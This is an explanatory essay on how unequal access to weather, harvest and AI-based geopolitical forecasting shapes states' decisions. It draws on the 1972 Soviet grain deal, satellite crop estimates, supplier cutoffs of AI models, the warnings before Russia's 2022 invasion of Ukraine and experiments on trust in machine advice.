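Protection rarely prevents the whole loss. At a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said that disaster managers should measure success by the harm they avoid, as when 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. If protection prevents only half the loss, the government should pay for it only when the probability is at least twice what would justify complete protection, or 20% in the example.

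The model also assumes that preparing doesn't change the chance of the event. That is true of a storm, but moving troops to a border can make a war more or less likely. A government deciding whether to move them needs a conditional forecast, which AI systems have been worse at.

### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

A storm forecast is just as useful to a port when every other port has it too. But a market forecast is most valuable to a buyer when sellers don't have it, because informed sellers would raise their prices.

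In July and August 1972, the Soviet Union bought about 440 million bushels of American wheat for roughly $700m. According to *The Russian Wheat Deal Hindsight vs. Foresight* (Luttrell, 1973), this was about 30% of an average American harvest and more than total US commercial wheat exports in the year from July 1971. Severe cold had killed about a third of the Soviet Union's winter grain, and a summer drought damaged more of the crop. The American companies selling the wheat did not know how much grain Soviet officials intended to buy.

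The American government made the purchases even cheaper by paying exporters a subsidy to sell wheat abroad for less than the domestic price, and it kept the export price low for several weeks after the sales began. It owed more than $300m in subsidies on these and other export sales. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that many of the sales could have gone ahead with smaller subsidies. It also said that a state trading monopoly, as a fully informed buyer, had an advantage over individual sellers with only partial information. The Washington Star reported that the trade had set American grain companies against each other.

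The Soviet Union paid about $1.59 a bushel. By August 1973 wheat cost $4.45, but only part of that difference reflects the value of knowing about the Soviet harvest. Luttrell lists several other causes of the price rise, including bad harvests elsewhere, changes in exchange rates and a collapse in the supply of Peruvian fish meal, which farmers fed to animals. In mid-August 1972, when traders already knew about the sales, they were pricing wheat for delivery the following May at $1.85, but it sold for 86 cents more. Soviet buyers knew about their own demand, but they probably didn't foresee the other causes either.

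Luttrell also thinks critics judged the Agriculture Department with hindsight. The United States had 865 million bushels left over from earlier harvests, and the department had spent two decades trying to get rid of surpluses. It claimed the sales had saved the Treasury $457m overall, but American consumers paid more for bread and meat.

Some American officials had expected the Soviet shortage. In *Soviet Grain, and Intelligence Failure?*, Marshall (1973) told Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, that the CIA's main analysts had estimated Soviet needs fairly accurately. In September 1971 the agency reported that Soviet reserves of edible wheat were near their minimum. In April 1972 it predicted that the Soviet Union would probably buy more grain that year even with average weather. It had also briefed Earl Butz, the agriculture secretary, about Soviet food shortages.

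Marshall blamed the failure mainly on communication. The CIA's written warnings were weaker than they could have been, and the Agriculture Department preferred its own analysis. Butz and a colleague had indicated they didn't want the CIA's regular reports. The department was also used to grain surpluses, so it saw a large foreign buyer as an opportunity. The United States had a reasonably good forecast but was still an unequipped state, because the officials responsible for the subsidy didn't use the forecast.

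A forecast of the harvest also wouldn't have been enough to predict the purchases, because Soviet leaders decided how much grain to buy. After the bad harvest of 1963, the government used rationing and lowered the quality of bread. In 1972 it was trying to give people more meat, which required more grain for animals, so it imported record amounts.

The United States later protected itself in a way that did not depend on forecasting. Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* describes a five-year agreement that began in October 1976. The Soviet Union had to buy at least 6 million tonnes of American grain a year and needed the American government's approval to buy more than 8 million. The approval requirement made it hard for the Soviet Union to make a huge purchase before the American government noticed.

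### Forecasting harvests by satellite

The United States also tried to forecast foreign harvests more accurately. In 1974 NASA, the Agriculture Department and the weather agency NOAA began the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE). The project arose partly from the Soviet purchases and partly from research on recognising crops from the air, which *An Overview of LACIE and the Outlook for Satellite Crop Inventory* (Erb, 1979) dates to the 1960s.

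LACIE estimated how much land was growing wheat and multiplied this by the expected yield. Landsat satellites photographed sample areas of 5 by 6 nautical miles every 18 days. An analyst labelled a small share of the points in each image as wheat or something else, mostly from how their appearance changed over the season. A computer used these labels to classify all 22,932 points. A statistical model predicted the yield from each region's monthly temperature and rainfall. The sample areas covered only 2–5% of the total area, but the project aimed to get within 10% of a country's true harvest 90% of the time.

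In August 1977, LACIE showed that the Soviet spring wheat harvest would be poor. The *Proceedings of the international symposium on remote sensing for observation and inventory* put it at about 21% below normal. LACIE's final estimate for all Soviet wheat was 91.4 million tonnes, and in January 1978 the Soviet government announced 92 million.

An accurate harvest estimate can hide larger errors in the figures behind it. GAO's *Crop Forecasting by Satellite* reviewed LACIE's previous phase, in which the Soviet estimate was also close to the true harvest, and found errors in the area and the yield that offset each other. For example, a forecaster who overestimates the area by 10% and underestimates the yield by 10% will be only 1% wrong about the harvest. LACIE was also inaccurate for Canadian wheat in that phase, and GAO called the project's success up to then mixed. Still, an approximate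 warning in August could help a government decide whether to keep subsidising exports, since that decision doesn't require an estimate within 1%.

### Weather forecasts in rich and poor countries

The best measurements of unequal forecasting come from weather, because researchers can check millions of weather forecasts within days. Manuel Linsenmeier and Jeffrey Shrader found in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* that a seven-day temperature forecast in a high-income country was, on average, more accurate than a one-day forecast in a low-income country. Forecasts have improved steadily since 1985, but the gap between rich and poor countries has remained.

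The gap exists partly because the weather is inherently harder to predict in some regions. Poorer countries also have fewer weather stations and balloons, and their stations report less often. More equipment could therefore narrow the gap but might not close it.

A country with a reliable seven-day forecast has most of a week to move people away from a flood, while its neighbour may have only a day. Our World in Data adds that low-income countries often have no early warning system, so even a good forecast may not reach the people in danger. *Global disparity in the supply of commercial weather and climate information services*, which covers more than 180 countries, found no relationship between a country's weather risks and its spending per person on commercial forecasts.

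Traditional weather forecasts come from physics models that need supercomputers. AI models learn patterns from past weather and, once trained, can produce forecasts at much lower cost. *AI can democratise weather forecasting* (Turner, 2025) argues that this will make good forecasts available to every country. Mozaffari, Charnley and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could instead widen the divide between rich and poor countries, because inequalities start in the data and grow as researchers develop and use the models.

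The clearest tests compare an AI model, AIFS, with a physics model, IFS, both from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025) compared their temperature forecasts from summer 2025. AIFS was more accurate in most places outside the tropics, but the improvement was uneven. In the northern hemisphere it depended largely on terrain and was larger in flat areas, possibly because they have more weather stations. The improvement was only weakly linked to income.

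In *Whose weather is it?*, Olivetti and Messori (2025) also looked at wind and at extreme heat and cold, and found a clearer pattern. AIFS improved forecasts in most regions and income groups, but on average it worked best in rich, densely populated areas. Both studies count the places where AIFS beat the physics model, so they don't directly show whether the gap in forecast accuracy between rich and poor countries narrowed. It could have narrowed if fewer places improved in poor countries but each improved by more.

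A third study, *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025), tested six AI models on weather from 2020. For forecasts two or more days ahead, every model made larger errors in richer countries. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but it probably has more to do with how error was measured than with the models. Many rich countries are in temperate regions, where temperatures change a lot from day to day. In a tropical city with steady temperatures, predicting the seasonal average every day produces small errors without any skill. The study also checked forecasts against a reconstruction of past weather that is partly based on a forecasting model, which may make errors look smaller where there are few weather stations.

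The evidence on rain is more encouraging. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the revised model forecast rain better than the physics model in all three main regions of the world. However, it predicted days with more than 10 mm of rain too rarely, which could be a serious weakness for a country worried about floods.

AI has improved weather forecasts in many places, but none of these studies shows that it has narrowed the gap between rich and poor countries. The World Bank's *Four conditions for AI in weather forecasts to deliver for development* says AI could help close the data gap if governments make it easier to collect and share data and if AI users help pay for it. It also says AI cannot yet replace existing forecasting models.

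### How politics may differ

A storm won't change course because ECMWF has predicted it, so the patterns a model learns from past storms should mostly hold for the next one. But a government that learns of a forecast about itself may change its plans. If Soviet officials had expected American satellites to reveal their poor harvest in 1972, for example, they could have bought their grain earlier or from other countries.

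Political forecasters also have much less data than weather forecasters. ECMWF runs AIFS four times a day and can soon compare each forecast with the actual weather worldwide. In July 1972, a CIA analyst trying to predict how much grain the Soviet Union would import after a disastrous harvest had only two recent cases to learn from, 1963 and 1965. fp21 names data scarcity and human unpredictability as the two main obstacles for AI in geopolitics.

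These differences make it hard to say how large a political forecasting gap would be. A country with inaccurate weather forecasts can build more stations or use one of ECMWF's models. It can't directly observe another government's cabinet discussions, but a rich country can't easily do so either. Rich and poor states might therefore be more equal in forecasting politics than in forecasting the weather, unless rich states can use AI or espionage to learn much more about what other governments intend.

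## What keeps good forecasting in a few states, and what spreads it

A country that can't build a forecasting system can still buy forecasts. In July 2026 FutureSearch charged $8 for its forecast about respiratory infections. According to Astral Codex Ten, human superforecasters would need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to study a question like that. At $8 each, a foreign ministry could buy 100 forecasts a day for $292,000 a year.

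Almost any government could afford that. But a state also needs information about the countries it deals with, staff who know what to ask, and officials who can act on the answers. If its tool runs on a foreign company's model, the company also has to keep supplying the model.

### Models and computing power

Few governments could train a leading AI model themselves. In 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues reported that industry leaders expected the cost to reach about $10bn by 2026. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. He warns that the leading countries could pull further ahead if AI systems become able to speed up AI development.

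A state can forecast with a model it didn't train. The London company Mantic raised £2.96m in August 2025, according to Startup Mag, and its system finished in the top ten of the Metaculus Cup the following spring. Running a tool is also cheap compared with building one. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect a government's warning system to answer far fewer queries than a public chatbot, so the queries would add little to its total cost.

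Good forecasting also spreads with time. Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. If so, ordinary models should match today's specialised systems in about nine months. The estimate was about nine months old in July 2026, and several people in the field thought it was too low. In November, Alexander put ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. The drop from nine months to six is only weak evidence that the specialised systems' lead is shrinking, because these are rough estimates from different sources.

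Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models were about four months behind closed ones. If the two lags add up, a state that downloaded an open model and did nothing to improve its forecasting would be about ten months behind the best systems. The true figure could be quite different, because the lag in general ability may not match the lag in forecasting. The state could also close some of the gap by writing its own scaffold.

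### Public and secret information

Forecasting systems get most of their information from public websites, which are open to rich and poor states alike, but some useful data costs money. Balakrishnan and colleagues put the price of a dataset licence at $5,000 to $500,000 a year. A large ministry could afford many of these licences, while a small one could afford a few for the datasets it particularly needed.

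Even a rich state can't buy records that nobody has kept. Most conflict datasets contain at most a few hundred cases. Balakrishnan and her co-authors would like tens of thousands, with details of the conditions before each conflict, the event that set it off and the beliefs of the people in charge. They add that British and American intelligence agencies may collect no data in some regions where a conflict could spread.

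A small state could therefore know more about its neighbours than a great power does. For example, bread prices are a better guide to unrest in Egypt than in Nigeria, where oil matters more. An official from the region would already know this and could choose which figures a forecasting system uses.

Secret information is much harder for a small state to get. Satellites, codebreakers and agents take decades and large budgets to build up, and few allies share everything they collect. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that companies build models that use public data about large regions, while governments build separate models for more sensitive material. The most secret of these would cover particular individuals. Analysts with security clearance would then compare the results.

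Secret information could help with the questions that public forecasting contests cover least, such as what a president has privately decided. But nobody has published a test of how much it improves an AI forecast. Balakrishnan and her co-authors say that leaders' intentions are hard to work out even from high-quality classified intelligence. Secrecy also makes a forecasting system more expensive and less convenient, because the government has to keep it on isolated computers and agencies may refuse to share their data with each other.

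A state that buys forecasts from abroad also risks revealing its plans through its questions. If a trade ministry asks an American company's system whether Washington would accept a 12% tariff on cars, the company can infer what the ministry is considering. The ministry could hide the question among hundreds of others, or run an open model on its own computers.

### Cheap predictions and expensive judgment

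*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that as machine learning makes predictions cheaper, good data and clear judgment become more valuable in war, because a prediction is of little use without them. The paper draws on the same economic reasoning that explains why demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper.

"Judgment" here means only deciding how much each possible outcome matters. In the cost-loss model, a tool supplies the probability of a storm, and people supply the cost of preparing and the loss from being unprepared. An accountant can estimate both for a port. But suppose a government can get a better trade deal by dropping its support for an ally. A tool might forecast that the ally would then be 40% likely to leave the alliance. It can't determine how much the alliance is worth to the government, and ministers may disagree about that for years.

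*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) sorts tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can do the work, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

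When officials can decide in advance what to do about each prediction, a few people at the top can set the rules and let machines apply them. A finance ministry might do this with routine purchases of grain or fuel. Most diplomatic and military decisions depend too much on the circumstances for that, so someone has to decide what to do about each prediction as it arrives. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that even junior officers will need to understand politics well and have enough technical skill to notice when a system has gone wrong.

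Goldfarb and Lindsay expect staff, leadership, doctrine, policy and culture to help decide which states win. If they are right, buying the best model would not be enough to gain an advantage. They ask, for instance, whether China's military has the skills, flexibility and experience to use its AI in a war. Large states don't automatically have these strengths. More predictions can bring more officials into each decision, any of whom may be able to block it. A small state whose ministers agree on what they want might act on an $8 forecast while a great power's agencies are still arguing about a much better one.

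The American grain sales of 1972 fit this account. A more accurate CIA forecast would probably have changed little, because the Agriculture Department wanted to sell its surplus.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue from economic theory and the history of military technology, and they don't estimate how large the effects will be. They also wrote before language models could forecast one-off political events about as well as strong human forecasters, so some tasks in the "little data" column may suit machines better than Goldfarb and Lindsay expected. Their point about judgment has held up better, because a model that forecasts a war more accurately still can't determine what its government should be willing to fight for.

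Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), adds that commercial AI works well partly because businesses operate within stable institutions, which war may lack. This suggests that the benefits of forecasting will vary by subject as well as by state. Elections, budgets and central bank meetings happen on a schedule and produce public records. Forecasting tools should be more dependable on these subjects than in war, and a small state can get much the same data on them as a large one.

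### When a supplier cuts off access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners and gave access to about 40 other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its findings within days. Of the eight other European cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

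In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. But it told the European Commission that it needed the American government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*.

On 12 June Anthropic switched off two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for customers worldwide. The American government had reportedly ordered the company to restrict them to US nationals, even among its own staff (Solicitors Journal, *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts*, 2026). A week later, Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, could still use the older preview version of Mythos, but that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not. On 27 June, Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos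 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported the first easing of the restrictions, which helped only Americans.

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's proposal. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. According to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic did not give the new version to the British institute either. Britain had been among the first to test the original, so early access to one model did not guarantee access to the next.

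The dispute over Mythos was about hacking, and other companies had models to offer, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, which the EU had received in May. But Fable 5 was a general-purpose model that a forecasting company could have built on, and any system that relied on it alone would have stopped working on 12 June. A state can reduce this risk by using a scaffold that works with several companies' models. That would help less if the companies were all American and the US government restricted them all at once.

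Companies can also cut off access for their own reasons. Segal suggests they might do this to a weaker state during a dispute over taxes or regulation. Even the American government depends on firms it doesn't fully control. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the company's AI, while American forces were using Claude in their operations against Iran.

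Restrictions on software have often failed in the long run. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread anyway and are now in everyday use on the internet. Solicitors Journal points out that today's leading models are easier to control, since companies keep them on their own servers and most users couldn't run them without a data centre. Open-weight models weaken that control, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

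### A lead of a few months in a crisis

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. If a state entered a crisis that short six months behind its rival in AI forecasting, the technology would not spread fast enough to help it. Whether the lag did any harm would depend on how much the best systems had improved over those six months.

Astral Codex Ten estimated that AI forecasting was improving by 0.9 points a month on a Metaculus scale. At that rate, a six-month delay would leave a state 5.4 points behind. That is slightly more than the gap that Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, estimated in July between the best AI systems, at about 31, and professional forecasters, at 36. He thought the best people and the best bots were by then too close to tell apart with confidence. The same delay would leave a state 0.6 points behind if progress slowed to 0.1 points a month, and 10.8 points behind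 if the original rate doubled.

A small difference in accuracy rarely changes a decision, and when it does, the added loss is usually small relative to the stakes. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if an attack caught it unprepared, and preparing would use up 30. It should prepare if the chance of an attack is above 30%. A leading tool correctly estimates the chance at 33%, but an older tool estimates 28%, so a government that relies on the older tool doesn't prepare. Its average loss is 33 instead of 30, a difference of only 3, because the chance of an attack was close to the 30% threshold.

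If the older tool's estimates were always 5 points too low, and the true chances in different crises were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the government would choose wrongly in about 5% of crises. Each mistake would add 2.5 to its losses on average, or 0.125 per crisis when averaged over all crises. Over 200 decisions of this size, the total would reach 25, a quarter of the loss from one attack it had failed to prepare for. On these assumptions, a lead of a few months would help very little in a single crisis, but the benefit would slowly add up over many decisions.

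The calculation assumes that the older tool makes small errors often. A lead would matter more if the older tool instead made occasional huge errors that the newer model avoided, such as giving a 2% chance to an attack that was almost certain. A lead could also matter more if Pruet and colleagues are right about traps, because one extra step of foresight might be enough to see the danger.

In a crisis, losing an AI forecasting tool would do more damage than having an older one, because human superforecasters might need longer than the whole crisis to replace the tool's forecasts. A government that relied on one foreign model could lose its quick forecasts when it most needed them, especially if the crisis was with the supplier's own government. An open model on the government's own computers would be a useful backup even if it were ten months out of date.

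### Governments as buyers and builders

Mantic has worked for the British government, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP article in The Straits Times. AFP does not report what the company forecast or how much it charged. The CIA has tried using AI to help its analysts anticipate foreign leaders' decisions. But Balakrishnan and colleagues found that, as of 2025, people still did most of the strategic warning work in the British and American intelligence services, and neither country had adopted AI for it on a large scale.

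The Dutch foreign ministry uses conflict forecasting, so adoption isn't limited to great powers. Much less is known about China. Balakrishnan and her co-authors guess from China's other work on AI that a Chinese warning system "could also be under development". Veniamin Veselovsky, one of Preseen's founders, told AFP he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems, but he offered no evidence.

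Veselovsky says hedge funds have been quicker to buy than governments because they can move fast when they see a chance to make money. Judgment, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, is also easier for them. A fund can calculate how much money a correct forecast of the oil price would be worth, while a foreign ministry may not agree internally on which outcome it wants.

Balakrishnan and colleagues give the most detailed estimate of what a government would pay to build its own forecasting system, in a report for SCSP and a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They recommend that Britain and the United States work together in three phases.

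| Phase | Staff | Start-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect and organise the data | 40–300 | Under $10m | $10–60m |
| 2. Build many separate models to assist analysts | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560m | $240–460m |
| 3. Combine them in one simulation | 400–600 | $520–1,060m | $80–120m |

These comparisons are rough, because the figures come from a 2019 estimate of what new American military space organisations would cost in staff and facilities. Training a model of the size imagined for the third phase could cost far more. According to the paper, that phase would also first require a "standard model" of how conflicts begin, as reliable as the theories physicists use for atoms. Social scientists have nothing close to that, so being unable to afford the third phase may not put a state at much of a disadvantage.

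The low estimate for running the second phase, $240m a year, would buy 30 million forecasts at $8 each. Most of a government's money would go on things the $8 forecast doesn't include, such as secret data, staff with security clearance and checks on whether the models work. One proposed check is to give a model only the information that analysts had before Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks and see whether it would have warned of the attack. But a language model's training data probably includes accounts of both, so a correct warning might come from those accounts rather than from forecasting skill.

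Most countries could afford something like the first phase, but the second would be a serious expense for all but the richest. Staff may be harder to find than money. The project would need data scientists and people who can test AI systems, and the paper warns against turning skilled analysts into data labellers. Some of the experts interviewed for it described middle managers in defence and security as old-fashioned and resistant to AI. Such resistance could leave a rich state unequipped even after heavy spending.

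Buying from companies costs less at first but gives the government less control. Balakrishnan and colleagues advise against relying on one supplier, because the technology is changing quickly and a company without competitors can raise its prices. The shutdown of June 2026 gives governments outside the United States another reason to follow this advice.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Publishing forecasts is the cheapest way to help a state with few resources. The VIEWS team publishes its conflict forecasts and has run a competition to compare models of conflict in Africa. A small government can use the forecasts to prepare for refugees or a disrupted trade route without building its own model. But public forecasts of violence don't cover what a trading partner will concede, and officials may learn little from broad ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts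 stability in Denmark and instability in Niger two years ahead.

Allies can share the cost of a forecasting system and avoid doing the same work twice. Balakrishnan and her co-authors suggest that Britain and the United States start together and perhaps include the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada and New Zealand). The partners would have to reconcile their data laws, and too many partners would slow the project down. Sharing within the alliance would not help states outside it.

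A partner may also hold back anything that would help its ally bargain against it. In 1930 Britain used its codebreaking to help the Americans while also reading American messages. A smaller ally that relied on a larger one's forecasts would be in a weak position if the two later disagreed about tariffs.

Open-weight models make a state more independent, because it can keep its questions private, add its own secret information, and go on using the model whatever a foreign government decides. According to Solicitors Journal, open models also often need much less computing power than the largest closed ones. However, the state still depends on companies to publish new models, and they could stop. Its rivals can use the same models too, so open models help a state catch up but can't put it ahead.

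In a website summary of their Chatham House report, *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs*, Cummings and Roff (2018) urged every government to develop and keep AI experts at home, because countries other than the United States and China could otherwise come to depend on those two for expertise. They also wanted people outside the technical professions to understand what AI can and can't do. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument gives another reason to spread that understanding, since diplomats and ministers who know a forecast's weaknesses can better judge when to rely on it.

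Keeping experts may be the hard part. China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Segal, but the United States attracts the most talented ones. American companies invested more than $109bn in AI in 2024, while the federal government budgeted about $3.3bn for non-military AI research in 2025, so even the US government would struggle to match what companies offer. A small state has a better chance if it aims for a few dozen people who can adapt and test existing models, instead of training its own models. Even these people would take years to develop, and they would be of little use if the government's leaders ignored them.

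## Whether leaders believe the forecast

A flawed tool can be worth more than a perfect one if officials trust it more, because officials who ignore some of a good tool's warnings lose part of its value. In the port example, the government saved an average of 0.265 a month by following the better tool. If the port's managers ignored half of its warnings at random, they would save half as much. A perfect tool would save 0.45 a month if they always followed it, but if they ignored half of its warnings it would save only 0.225, less than the 0.265 from always following the flawed tool.

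Trusting a bad tool can be worse than having none. If the tool that catches 80% of storms also raised a false alarm in more than about 38% of quiet months, the port would be better off without it.

Militaries have both rejected correct information from automated systems and trusted incorrect information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite mistake. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Operators usually left the Patriot system on its automated settings.

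Psychologists use *automation bias* to mean excessive reliance on a machine, and *algorithm aversion* to mean the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

American and British intelligence agencies forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine months before it began on 24 February 2022. People made this forecast, not an AI system, but the case is unusually well documented. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders in Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe.

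Russian troops began gathering near Ukraine in September 2021. At the end of October, the CIA and Britain's MI6 sent Kyiv memos setting out their fears. In early November the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow to warn that Washington knew Russia's plans. The American government did not keep the trip secret, according to BBC's *Ukraine*. When Burns came back, President Biden asked him whether Putin would invade, and he said yes. By January the Americans expected Russian troops to attack from several directions, including Belarus, and to land at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv. They also knew of a plan to assassinate President Zelenskiy.

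Most of the NATO intelligence chiefs who heard the warning in November were sceptical. French and German agencies thought Putin was bluffing to put pressure on Ukraine. The French ambassador in Kyiv later said that his government had the same information about the troops at the border but disagreed about what Putin was thinking.

The doubters had some good reasons. Russian planners reportedly thought that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight, but even that would have been 4 million people, far more than the invading force could handle. European analysts concluded that an invasion would fail and that Putin was too rational to try it. The plan was a bad one, but he tried it anyway. Poland's intelligence service saw that the troops in Belarus were mostly new recruits, short of fuel and ammunition, and took them for a distraction from a smaller attack in the east.

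Allies were also warier of American intelligence because the American and British governments had used dubious intelligence to justify invading Iraq in 2003. One European foreign minister told the American secretary of state that he or she had believed the Americans in 2003. The Americans shared far more than usual in 2021, but they often hid where the most sensitive information came from to protect their sources, so allies had to accept some of it on trust.

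Zelenskiy worried instead that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, and he suspected that Putin wanted this. In terms of the cost-loss model, he thought preparing would be very expensive, so he would have needed to be quite sure of an attack before preparing was worthwhile. French and German officials were also telling him to ignore the Americans. In February, Ukrainian border guards intercepted a message in which the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus reported that his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelenskiy heard the recording and still wasn't convinced.

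President Zelenskiy's doubts about an invasion delayed Ukraine's defence. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded the army, wanted martial law so that he could move his troops into position. The government refused until the morning of the invasion, so his generals could not carry out most of their plans. Thousands of civilians who might have left or stocked up on food were caught in a war zone. Zaluzhnyi says the lack of preparation did Ukraine serious harm in the first days, although he is a possible election rival to Zelenskiy. A general in Ukrainian military intelligence thinks that if the president had warned the public, millions would have fled and the country would probably have fallen.

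Nobody can test who is right, but some preparations were cheap and easy to hide. Military intelligence officers rented safe houses around Kyiv under cover of a training exercise. On 18 February a Western official spent three hours telling the head of military intelligence how Russia planned to seize Hostomel airfield. The briefing helped Ukraine prepare a last-minute defence, and it narrowly won the battle there. Zelenskiy's fear of panic is a stronger reason to avoid public warnings than to avoid quiet planning of this kind.

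Trusting Washington completely would have been a mistake too. American and British officials expected Russia to take Kyiv within weeks, partly because they relied on the Russian army's own inflated estimates of its strength. When Ukraine's defence minister asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in November, it firmly refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, whom people pity but won't buy expensive medicine for. The American forecast of a quick defeat therefore harmed Ukraine, as did Ukraine's own doubt that Russia would invade. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the British defence think-tank RUSI at the start of the invasion, concluded that the Western assessments had largely proved correct but were no substitute for strategy.

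### Experiments on machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study in *International Studies Quarterly* is the largest experiment on whether people follow an AI's advice on a military task. It covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to use the shape of a plane's wings and tail to decide whether the plane belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

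After five practice rounds, everyone did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden plane. In most rounds they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

How much people knew about AI affected how often they changed their answer after getting its input. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Their explanation is that people who know a little overestimate how well they understand AI, while people who know a lot are aware of its limits.

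These differences are fairly small, and the percentages don't measure automation bias directly, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates come from the easier rounds, where people could check the advice by looking at the plane, and are adjusted for how well each person had done in practice. The adjustment matters because the public got only 52% of practice rounds right, and people who are close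 to guessing have good reason to take advice.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The public switched equally often whether or not the adviser was well tested. The cadets' response is encouraging for governments that want officials to judge a tool by its record. But it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference between the groups, since the cadets also knew more about AI and took part three years later.

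Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because, although they say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, they appear to have included trials in which it agreed. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all their rounds, so they would have received advice in roughly 519 of the easier ones, with or without a contradiction. They counted 516. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who identified a plane correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice.

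Neither experiment closely resembles a president reading a forecast. Nobody can check a 30% chance of invasion by looking, the way they can check an aircraft's identity by the shape of its wing. The AI adviser gave only a recommendation, whereas a language model can also give reasons and answer questions. The cadets were making ten quick decisions for a little course credit, with no careers or alliances to protect.

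Accuracy could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A foreign ministry whose tool had been right about elections and budgets for three years might stop checking its forecasts and miss a serious mistake.

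### How many forecasts it takes to check a tool

An official can guard against both mistakes by checking a tool's record. That record builds up quickly for common events, but it may never be long enough for the events that matter most to a government.

Suppose a tool gives a 5% chance to each event in a long series, and the events are independent. The official wants to know whether the true chance is 5% or 10%. She uses a standard statistical test that would wrongly reject an accurate tool 5% of the time and would catch the inaccurate one 80% of the time. The number of forecasts she needs is about

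[(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 185

In 185 forecasts, a leader should see about 9 events if the risk is 5% and about 18 if it is 10%. In 20 forecasts, she should see about one event if the risk is 5% and two if it is 10%, and luck could easily produce either count at either risk.

All 185 forecasts have to give a probability of about 5% and have known outcomes. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* describes a tournament in which people made an average of 121 forecasts over two years, at all levels of probability. Some of them learned from their scores and became much better than chance, but 121 forecasts would be too few to check how accurate any one person was about 5% risks.

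A tool that forecasts drone attacks on dozens of Ukrainian districts could produce 185 suitable forecasts within days, while one that gives the chance of war between the United States and China once a year would need 185 years. It would need nearly a thousand years if the question were whether the annual risk was 1% or 2%.

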